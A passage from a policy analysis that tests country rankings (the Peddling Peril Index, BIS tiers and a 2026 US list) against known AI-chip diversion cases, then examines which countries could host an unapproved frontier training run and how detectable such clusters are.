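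BIS could fairly object that capping a country's chip imports doesn't accuse it of anything, and that it never meant the tiers as a list of likely smuggling routes. But in that case, the middle tier isn't evidence that US officials had identified Malaysia or Thailand as a particular diversion risk by January 2025.

### Where the PPI ranks them

The PPI is the fairer test. Its compilers gathered their information in 2022 and 2023 and published the ranking in June 2024. Most of the known shipments came later, and so did all the charges, the earliest of which Singapore brought in February 2025. The compilers could not have adjusted their scores to fit the chip cases. (BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule before the charges too, but its officials were already looking into Megaspeed in 2024.)

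The table lists the ranks and scores Albright and colleagues published for ten places that matter to the chip trade. Rank 1 is the best.

| Place | PPI rank | Score (of 1,300) | PPI tier | Below its pass mark? | Listed in November 2026? | Chip case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 | Two | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 18 | 1,008 | One | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 898 | Two | No | No | No |
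| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | Two | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | 50 | 793 | One | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | 54 | 780 | One | Yes | No | No |
| Thailand | 55 | 776 | Two | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | 62 | 734 | One | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | 90 | 600 | Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong | 95 (same score as China) | 578 | One | Yes | No | As a destination |

All six case countries are in the better half of the PPI ranking. If cases were unrelated to rank, that would happen about 1.4% of the time. So the PPI is informative about chip cases, but countries with good export controls were more likely to turn up in one than countries with bad controls, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect.

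Using the pass marks to flag countries was a choice, and the compilers never offered them as a warning of diversion. Other cut-offs give much the same result:

| Rule for flagging a country | Countries flagged | Case countries flagged | Random pick of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bottom half of the ranking | 100 | 0 of 6 | 3.0 |
| Less than half the points | 121 | 1 of 6 | 3.6 |
| Below its own tier's pass mark | 133 | 2 of 6 | 4.0 |
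| Less than two-thirds of the points | 159 | 3 of 6 | 4.8 |

Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot join many of the treaties that earn points for international commitment, and it got only 33 of the 100 points there. With all 100, it would still have been flagged, because its total would have been 801, which is 66 short of its pass mark. Not being in the UN may also have lowered its score elsewhere, since the compilers rely on UN tables for some indicators.

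The scores for legislation are even stranger. Among the four Southeast Asian case countries, the order by quality of law is exactly the order by number of cases:

| Country | PPI points for legislation (of 200) | Appearances in the case record |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 198 | 6 |
| Singapore | 192 | 3 |
| Thailand | 180 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 1 |

Four countries would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is no reason to believe that export-control laws attract smugglers. It is more likely that countries with a lot of high-technology trade both write such laws and have more goods for smugglers to divert. Countries also earn points for laws about nuclear goods. Malaysia scores 198, the same as Germany, although its catch-all control covers support for weapons of mass destruction and probably not the sale of chips for a chatbot.

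Malaysia and Singapore appear most often in the known cases so far, even though both have working export-control systems. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, says that Indonesia has no dedicated export-control regime and that Thailand hasn't fully implemented its framework, so a buyer in either country may be able to re-export goods without clear legal consequences. This is a sensible reason to worry about Indonesia and Thailand in future, but it doesn't explain the cases so far.

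### The part of the PPI that worked

The PPI's three tiers match the chip cases far better than its scores do.

| PPI tier | Countries | Case countries | Share with a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: can supply weapons-related goods | 56 | Japan, Taiwan | 3.6% |
| Two: transshipment concern | 58 | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | 6.9% |
| Three: all others | 86 | None | 0% |

Flagging every Tier Two country, regardless of score, would have caught four of the six case countries with 58 flags. Flagging the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule would have taken 153 flags to catch the same four. Within Tier Two, Singapore ranks first of the 58, Malaysia fifth and Thailand twelfth. Only Indonesia, in 33rd place, is in the lower half.

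None of this contradicts what the compilers claim for their index. Albright and colleagues suggest five criteria that a supplier government might use to decide that a country is a "destination of diversion concern", and they say the PPI is useful for one of them, the adequacy of export controls. Another criterion is the volume of transit and transshipment, which the total score leaves out. Using the total score by itself to identify where chips are diverted would be a mistake.

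### A list drawn up after the cases

The five-country list does best in the test by a wide margin, but this proves very little, because anyone who had followed the news up to October could have written a list that scored as well. By 19 November 2026, US and Taiwanese prosecutors had already announced the charges involving Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Malaysian customs had made both of its airport seizures.

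Such a person would probably have scored better than BIS by including Taiwan and Japan, both of which BIS left out. BIS hasn't explained why. It may have counted in Taiwan's favour that Taiwan's own prosecutors brought the case there, and the Japanese route is known from only one indictment. Diplomacy could explain the omission equally well.

An earlier version of the list may also have named Norway and South Africa, according to a report by The Information cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). With those two included, four of the seven flagged countries would have had a known chip case, or 57% instead of 80%. Norway had been an exempt ally under the AI Diffusion Rule and is 12th in the PPI. South Africa is 41st and clears its pass mark by 11 points. Neither has a known chip case, so if that report was accurate, officials were considering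 something other than the public record of smuggling.

A real test of the list would use the version as of 19 November 2026 and count only chips shipped after that date. Results would be slow to arrive, because American prosecutors have sometimes taken two years or more to bring charges. The test would also have to exclude any countries that BIS adds in the meantime, since otherwise the list would again reflect known cases instead of predicting new ones.

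### Brazil

Brazil is the only listed country without a known case. If the list is a prediction about smuggling, Brazil is either a false positive or a country where smuggling has so far gone undetected.

But the list may also reflect concern about remote access to chips, as well as smuggling. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes BIS as treating remote access to controlled computing power as a separate diversion pathway. A country could then belong on the list because Chinese companies might rent chips there, which would fit the theory that the real target is TikTok's planned data centre at Pecém. Checking this would require a list of data-centre tenants, which nobody has published.

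Fedasiuk calls Brazil "the outlier" of the five in his Hindustan Times interview. He suggests it is a major hub of computing power and has less stringent rules on disclosing who operates a business. Looser disclosure rules would matter for smuggling as well as rental, since anonymous companies are useful for both. He says he doesn't follow the Brazilian market closely, so this is an informed guess.

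In June 2022, BIS named Brazil as one of 17 common transshipment points for restricted goods bound for Russia or Belarus. Brazil also falls short on the PPI, with 793 points against a pass mark of 867, but only because it can supply nuclear-related goods and so has to meet the higher standard. It would have passed comfortably in Tier Two.

Four of the five listed countries have a smuggling case. Brazil does not, but it should stay in the test because removing it would mean dropping the only miss after seeing the result. The rental claim is untested.

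### What the case record leaves out

Better detection might explain why countries that score well on the PPI have more known cases. The index gives points for good enforcement, so high scorers could detect more cases even if they had less smuggling.

Domestic policing is a weak explanation for which countries appear in the cases, because each of the six appears in at least one charge brought by a foreign authority. American prosecutors named Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan, and Taiwanese prosecutors named Indonesia and Japan. The list would be the same if Malaysian customs and Singaporean police had not investigated at all. Domestic policing does affect how many cases a country has, which distorts comparisons such as Malaysia's six appearances against Indonesia's one.

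A different detection bias remains. Prosecutors in the United States mostly see schemes that start with an American purchase, and those in Taiwan see schemes that start in Taiwan. A reseller in India or the Gulf who bought second-hand servers locally and flew them to China would break US re-export rules, but prosecutors in both places might never learn of it. The lack of cases in India and the Emirates therefore partly reflects where prosecutors are looking.

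Large hubs also have more trade to divert. If two countries each lose 0.5% of the servers that pass through them, one that handles 100,000 servers a year loses 500, while one that handles 100 loses about one every two years. The first will almost certainly have a case on record and the second almost certainly won't, even though their controls are equally good. A proper comparison would divide diverted chips by chips handled, but nobody has reliable figures for either. CNA quotes an adviser to AI companies who says that most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia, but the same article cites UN figures that put Thailand and Malaysia among the world's top recipients of data-centre investment in 2025.

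The rules also shape the record. Buyers in the six case countries generally needed no licence under the October 2023 controls, so a test of that licence list against the six would give zero out of six. BIS may have chosen the wrong countries in 2023, or smugglers may have gone where they didn't need a licence, in which case the list scored zero because it deterred them from using the countries it covered. The case record alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

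The United Arab Emirates is a difficult case. BIS named it as a transshipment point for Russia in 2022, required licences for its chips from 2023, and relaxed its controls in July 2026. To justify the relaxation, BIS cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and its "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of US technology, and also mentioned Emirati promises to invest in American AI infrastructure. No chip case contradicts the claim about diversion. But buyers in the Emirates have needed a licence for almost the whole period that the case record covers, so the lack of cases there is not directly comparable to a lack of cases in a country where anybody could order chips.

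Finally, what counts as a case changes with the law. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that, according to House committee figures, the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A Chinese buyer who can get an H200 under licence has no need to smuggle one through Malaysia, so a fall in H200 cases could reflect US policy rather than any change in Malaysia.

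### The same test with Russia

There are only six case countries, so it helps to look at another trade in restricted goods that involves more countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned the sale of many electronic parts and machines to Russia, and traders elsewhere began supplying these goods.

Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *A Strategic Challenge*, checked their own index against this trade. They took 31 countries that had a role in supplying Russia and looked up their scores in the 2021/2022 edition of the PPI, which they had published before the invasion. The 31 fall into four groups:

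- 17 transshipment points that BIS had named, including China, India, Turkey, Singapore, Brazil and the Emirates;
- three more transshipment countries that the authors identified themselves (Estonia, Finland and Latvia);
- seven countries whose goods turned up in Russian weapons programmes, among them the United States, Germany, Japan and Switzerland;
- four that supplied Russia with munitions and military equipment (Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria).

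The 31 averaged 728, well above the average of 546 for all countries in that edition, and 24 of them scored more than half the points. This is partly to be expected, because countries that make advanced components tend to be rich and have good export controls. The 17 transshipment points resemble the chip cases more closely. They average 725 and, as a group, score above the world average in all five parts of the index.

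Applying the later edition's pass marks to these earlier scores flags 11 of the 17, or 65%. That is no better than chance, because only 69 of the 200 countries had more than half the points in 2021, so at least 131, or 66%, would have fallen below their pass mark. The PPI did worse than random selection for chips and about the same as random selection for Russia.

The index did separate out the four weapons suppliers, whose enforcement scores averaged −91 out of a possible 400. So it is useful for identifying governments that deliberately ignore sanctions, but much less useful for identifying places where private traders reroute goods despite the government's good intentions. All six chip case countries arguably fall into the second group.

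The tiers were again consistent with the known cases. None of the 31 countries was in Tier Three, and none of the six chip case countries is either. Albright and colleagues note that the PPI had already classified every country in their study as a potential supplier or transshipment point.

BIS's list of 17 transshipment points for Russia can be tested as a fourth ranking, and it predates all the chip cases. Two of the 17, Singapore and Taiwan, later had a chip case. They make up a third of the case countries and 12% of the flagged ones, a much higher hit rate than for the middle tier or the PPI. But the list omits Malaysia, and it includes many of Russia's neighbours and customs partners, such as Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are of little use for getting servers to Shenzhen.

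Kyrgyzstan shows how a single score for each country can miss risks that come from ties between countries. It scored 687 points, enough to pass in Tier Two. The authors still put it among the transshipment points with poor enforcement, because it belongs to a customs union with Russia that minimises checks on goods travelling between them. For chips, the equivalent information would be data on family firms, shipping companies and business partnerships that connect Malaysia or Singapore with China.

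### Counting goods instead of arrests

Economists have studied the same rerouting using trade statistics, which don't depend on police or officials discovering it. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov tracked Western exports of individual products to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after the invasion. Exports to all three rose sharply while exports to Russia collapsed, and the increase was larger for sanctioned goods than for others.

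The method relies mainly on comparing sanctioned goods with ordinary ones. In an invented example, Western exports of ordinary goods to a country rise from $10 million to $15 million, while exports of sanctioned goods rise from $10 million to $40 million. If demand for both would otherwise have grown by half, sanctioned exports should have reached $15 million, and something else must explain the remaining $25 million. A general boom in the country would raise both kinds of export, so it can't account for the difference.

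Some of the increase in exports to Kazakhstan could be innocent. Kazakh shops that used to buy Western electronics from a wholesaler in Moscow may now import them directly, which would raise exports to Kazakhstan without any goods reaching Russia. The statistics also can't identify the company that moved the goods. But the method doesn't depend on how actively local police investigate, and it captures cases that prosecutors never hear about.

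Armenia (786), Kazakhstan (724) and Kyrgyzstan (687) all had above-average PPI scores in 2021. So the trade data, which don't have the detection bias of criminal cases, also show goods moving through countries that scored reasonably well. This makes police activity a less convincing explanation for the PPI's poor match with the chip cases.

For chips, the closest thing to a test so far is the gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. The gap points to Malaysia, which already has the most known cases.

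### Do reputable countries check identities better?

A diverter usually needs a company to name on the order form, preferably an anonymous one. *Global Shell Games* (2012), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested the expectation that such companies are easy to get in places with a bad reputation and hard to get elsewhere.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation agents in 182 countries. International standards against money laundering call for the true owner of a company to be identifiable, so a careful agent should ask for certified proof of the customer's identity. The researchers recorded what each agent asked for. They also varied the emails at random, so that some seemed to come from a harmless customer and others hinted at corruption or terrorism.

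Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Agents in tax havens and in poorer countries followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers estimate that a customer would have to approach about three times as many agents in a tax haven as in a rich country before one offered an untraceable company.

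One plausible reason is that foreign governments had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their rules while paying less attention to their own agents, and reputations had not caught up with what agents actually did.

The experiment is more than a decade old, and ownership rules have changed in many countries since. It covered emails about forming companies, not orders for servers, and an agent who seems lax in a first reply may still ask for a passport before signing anything. But it has a major advantage over the case record because the researchers sent comparable requests everywhere. An agent in Delaware had the same chance of being caught as an agent in the Cayman Islands, regardless of how active the local police were.

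Nobody has published a similar experiment for AI chips. A researcher could send the same request for 50 servers to resellers in 40 countries and record which ask who the end user is. This would cost far less than a criminal investigation, and it would produce a figure for India and Brazil as easily as for Malaysia.

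## Which countries could host a frontier training run that no authority had approved?

Hardly any government claims the power to authorise a training run, which is a basic problem for ranking the countries that could host an unauthorised one. A ranking of diversion risk can at least be compared with arrests and seizures.

### Do developers need permission to train?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to get a permit before training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but does not need its approval. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists the developer's other duties as adversarial testing, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity.

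California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The state's 2025 act covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold, and adds duties for companies with revenue above $500 million (A&O Shearman, *California adopts landmark AI law*). These large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). The fine is up to $1 million per violation (Bloomberg Government, *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025)), far less than the billion dollars or more that the chips for such a run would cost.

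New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The original act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model in some circumstances, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state revised the text in 2026, but even the original ban would have applied only after training. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of model development. The government has still influenced releases informally. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress sees the later go-ahead for a broad launch as government approval in practice, though it came after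 the training run was over.

China requires a security assessment and registration for many public AI services. Its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't create a permit requirement for training.

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would go further by prohibiting the development of superintelligent systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The British bill, a private member's bill without government backing, is unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Because the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do to the country's security, a developer might not know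 until after training whether it had broken the law.

A training run can currently be unauthorised in only a few ways, mainly by breaching US export controls on the chips. A ranking that counts other kinds of run as unauthorised has to rely on rules that have only been proposed.

### Agreements that would create such a rule

The strictest detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. In 90 days, about three H100s could reach the lower threshold and about 330 could reach the upper one.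 The agreement would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

Developers already train models above these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because algorithms get more out of the same computation each year.

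*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them set a numerical cap on training: those by MIRI, Anthony Aguirre, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | H100s that could reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 330 |
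| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,300 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 330,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 330,000 |

Which countries could host an unapproved run depends largely on where the cap is set. Exceeding it could take 330 H100s, which a university could own, or 330,000 in one place, which is beyond nearly every country. But Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also require a licence for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so an unlicensed run could break their rules with about 3,300 chips.

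Countries that stay outside an international agreement are its obvious weak point. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories deny them high-end hardware and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI's draft agreement adds sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten cover, they record only MIRI's as restricting non-members' use of cloud computing. Without that restriction, a developer in a non-member state could rent chips in a member state's data centre.

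In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. A state would be certified if its regulation met agreed standards. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

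Certification would itself be a country ranking, with two categories and severe consequences. An inspector could assess a country's laws and regulators without knowing about every data centre, and a government would have a commercial reason to police its own developers. But a state with good laws might still pass even if it knew little about what happened in its data centres, and the Peddling Peril Index gave high marks to several countries through which chips were later allegedly diverted. The trade ban could also be hard to apply, since AI might contribute to almost any product.

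### How large would the cluster have to be?

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, based on Nvidia's specification for its server. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a capital cost of $3 billion to $5 billion. Scaling those figures gives:

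| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | about 3,300 | 4–6 MW | $100–160 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | about 33,000 | 42–59 MW | $1.0–1.6 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 160,000 | 210–290 MW | $5–8 billion |

The largest size is close to outside estimates of the biggest training runs of 2025. Developers may well have exceeded it since then, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

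### Which countries have that much?

Many countries could host a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suitable for advanced AI in 32 countries. Some of those countries may not have 3,300 H100s in one place. But a cluster of this size needs only 4 to 6 megawatts, so a country not on the list could add one fairly quickly if somebody would sell it the chips.

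A related census covers only GPUs in public clouds. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises it as dividing countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no significant compute. The census would miss a cluster that its owner does not rent out, which is a serious gap if the concern is an unapproved run.

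**10²⁶ FLOP.** The United States and China qualify clearly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 99 large sites and estimates that the biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% as much, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. (This conversion uses 8-bit arithmetic, and Huawei's chips could do relatively better or worse in a real run.)

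Malaysia could probably host an unapproved frontier training run too. Epoch AI covers two sites in Johor, and the country has 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds. A few other countries may have a suitable site, but the public figures are too incomplete to identify them.

The United Kingdom shows how quickly a country can become able to host a frontier training run. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) built an inventory of data centres from public evidence and project that British AI data centres will use 8.1 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, 28 times as much as in 2024. That implies an average draw of about 33 megawatts in 2024, enough for at most 25,000 H100s in the whole country. The electricity projected for 2030 would support around 700,000.

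Only the United States clearly has a single site that could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. Epoch AI finds that the five largest data centres are all American, and each has at least 769,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 could in theory finish the run in ten days, while Horinger, in China, would need about 140. China may have a larger site that outsiders have not measured, so its exclusion is uncertain.

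Estimates of national totals are less certain than this ordering. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the United States at about three-quarters of global cluster performance in May 2025 and China at 15%, but the dataset covered only 10–20% of the total (Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*). Xie and colleagues give the United States 73% of projected AI data-centre capacity in 2030 and China only 5%, but they rely on publicly disclosed plans, and Chinese operators probably disclose less. Even the 2.5 gigawatts they project for China would power nearly two million H100s, or about a dozen clusters of the largest size in the table.

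### Newer chips, longer runs and linked sites

The cluster sizes assume H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and 90 days, but none of these is fixed. The next table changes them one at a time, cumulatively, for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It counts one Blackwell B200 as 2.5 H100s.

| Assumption | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, 90 days | about 160,000 H100s |
| Switch to B200s | about 65,000 B200s |
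| Train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic | about 33,000 B200s |
| Run for 180 days | about 16,000 B200s |

The 8-bit row is a best case, since few developers could do every step at that precision. But newer chips need less power for the same work. Colossus 2's computing hardware draws about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 for an actual H100. At that rate, the last row would need about 34 megawatts before cooling, less than the basic 10²⁶ case with H100s. Any country that can host that basic run in three months therefore has enough power for the larger run if it uses newer chips and takes six months.

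Training across linked data centres would also add countries to the list, because a country's total computing power would matter more than the size of its largest data centre. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reports that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate data centres with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, though its experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones. If the method worked at frontier scale, China could easily host a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Malaysia would be borderline, because a single developer would need about 80% of the 200,000 H100s that the country might have, according to the earlier rough estimate.

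Linked sites can be in different countries. If a third of a training run took place in each of Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, a country ranking would have no sensible way to record it. An agreement that counted computation by developer could handle such a run more easily than one that counted it by territory.

New construction will probably change the list more than any of these adjustments. A gigawatt site would have enough power for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s when it was only 30% complete. But large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which Europe triples its 5% share of the world's AI computing power by 2031. In that scenario, most of the new capacity would start up only in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe decided to build it in 2026. Electricity is another limit, since only a few countries have enough for several gigawatt sites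 (Epoch AI, 2025).

Xie and colleagues expect the ten largest national markets to have 93% of AI data-centre capacity in 2030. The remaining 7%, about 3.4 gigawatts, would power roughly 80 clusters of 33,000 H100s each, so a treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could not safely ignore the countries outside the top ten.

### Why this isn't the diversion ranking

The United States and China have the most AI capacity but hardly appear in diversion rankings, because the United States writes the export rules and China is where smugglers want the chips to go. The UK was an exempt ally under the AI Diffusion Rule and has no known chip diversion case, but Xie and colleagues put it third for projected AI capacity in 2030. Singapore, by contrast, is on the US diversion list and appears in several cases, but its AI data centres would use only 58% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, compared with an eightfold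 rise in Malaysia. Malaysia would rank fairly high for both diversion risk and capacity, which is rare.

Training a frontier model takes expertise as well as chips. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train notable models. Many countries with large data centres have no developer that has trained a model at frontier scale. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up.

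The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs MIRI's proposed agreement, so they would write the cap while being the countries most able to break it and to discourage questions about themselves. The draft partly addresses this conflict of interest by letting each verify the other's compliance independently. That seems more promising than asking a joint body to rank its own leading members, but it depends on each country tolerating the other's scrutiny of its most valuable industry.

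### A private run and a state project

A private developer might look for a country whose government would not scrutinise its training run, but it would have a reason to move only if an important country adopted a cap. Today it can train in the United States without a permit. The present location of AI companies is therefore weak evidence of where they would go.

Such a developer would have to get the chips from someone. The five largest American cloud and technology companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A permissive country full of Amazon's and Microsoft's chips is therefore less worrying than its total capacity suggests, if those companies obey US rules and the US government supports the cap. The host could seize the chips, but that would be hard to hide. A better indicator than total capacity would be the capacity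 owned by local companies and by foreign companies beyond the US government's reach.

A state running its own project can pay for it without expecting revenue, restrict what employees say, and control the customs service and electricity regulator whose records might otherwise expose it. The project may also be legal at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur in the other jurisdictions it studied. Governments often don't publish their rules for these areas, so an outsider who finds no rule can't tell whether one exists.

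State projects are plausible. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists to examine how such a project could work and how it might fail. If the US government ran one with money from Congress, only an international agreement could make it unauthorised.

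The possible responses also depend on whether the developer is a private group or the host government itself. A host government that discovers a private run can have its power cut off the same day. If the host government is the developer, other governments are left with inspections it may refuse, sanctions, a chip embargo or force. An embargo would work slowly against a state with a large stock of chips, and would be weaker still against one that makes its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei's chips have still helped to fill a site like Horinger.

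I would expect the two risks to produce almost opposite rankings.

 

The main indicators for private runs are spare computing capacity outside American ownership and a government that doesn't know who is using it. For state projects, the main indicators are public money, domestic chips and the ability to keep a large programme secret. Together, these three point to a handful of powerful states.

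### Would anyone notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of limits on AI into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding undeclared clusters. They conclude that finding undeclared clusters would be the first of these to fail as a cap was lowered. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for limits on AI, so they have little motive to exaggerate the difficulty of enforcing them.

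| Size of cluster | If nobody tries to hide it | If someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 H100-equivalents | Detection becomes much harder | Harder still |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| Above 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to conceal |

The cluster for 10²⁵ FLOP, at 3,300 H100s, is in the first row, the one for 10²⁶ is in the second, and the one for 5 × 10²⁶ is in the third. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ is so low that inspectors could not rely on finding violators from outside. Enforcing it would depend much more on tracking chips from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Tracking new chips would not cover those already sold.

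The evidence for the 10,000 figure is weaker than the paper's frequent use of it suggests. The figure rests on one open-source study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The paper acknowledges that four is a very small sample and that intelligence agencies may do considerably better than public researchers.

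They also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a very loose upper bound on the size of one cluster, since those chips probably have thousands of owners. Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would fill four clusters of the largest size, but there is no evidence that anyone has gathered them in one place.

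As with rented chips, finding the data centre may not reveal who is using it, as Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. An unapproved run could take place in a publicly mapped building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking for implausible explanations, such as a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. For the largest American sites, such checks would matter far more than satellite images.

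### No cases to test against

No hidden frontier-scale cluster appears to have been publicly confirmed, and Koopmanschap and Barten name none. The closest case is the US claim that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand, but the claim doesn't specify a particular training run or its size.

The diversion test had six case countries, but there are no known cases of unauthorised frontier training, so nobody can calculate hit rates or false alarms. The absence of cases could mean that nobody has attempted such a run, that someone has done so undetected, or that there has been no rule to break.

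Researchers could still check parts of a ranking by comparing estimates of a country's capacity with later permits and satellite images, and by testing a detection method on known data centres that its designers have not seen. Neither check would show whether a government would tolerate an unapproved run or start one itself. If one analyst rated the United Arab Emirates as more willing than Canada and another rated it as less willing, nobody could tell from events so far which analyst was wrong.

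## Does listing a country reduce diversion, or should firms and chips be screened instead?

Within two weeks of BIS announcing the Remote Access Rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The rule doesn't require a halt, since suppliers can apply for licences and American-owned buyers don't need one. But according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report, Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. One cloud executive said nobody knew how to apply for the licence that data centres need to keep serving large Chinese customers.

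The halt may not last. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) calls it temporary and cites a source who says there is a mechanism for releasing the delayed servers, but gives no date.

Nvidia's reported halt doesn't include Brazil, although Brazil is on the same list, so the company was probably reacting to more than the list. Chinese developers rent many of Nvidia's chips in the four Southeast Asian countries, and Nvidia may have few orders from Brazil to stop.

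### Costs so far

The largest reported cost is to a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. According to CNA, bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. At $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips, that would pay for a cluster of roughly 10,000 to 17,000 H100s.

The country list is not to blame for all of this. A data centre that serves ByteDance on this scale would need a licence in an unlisted country too. The timing also complicates a before-and-after comparison. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that some data-centre deals in Malaysia were on hold before BIS issued the rule.

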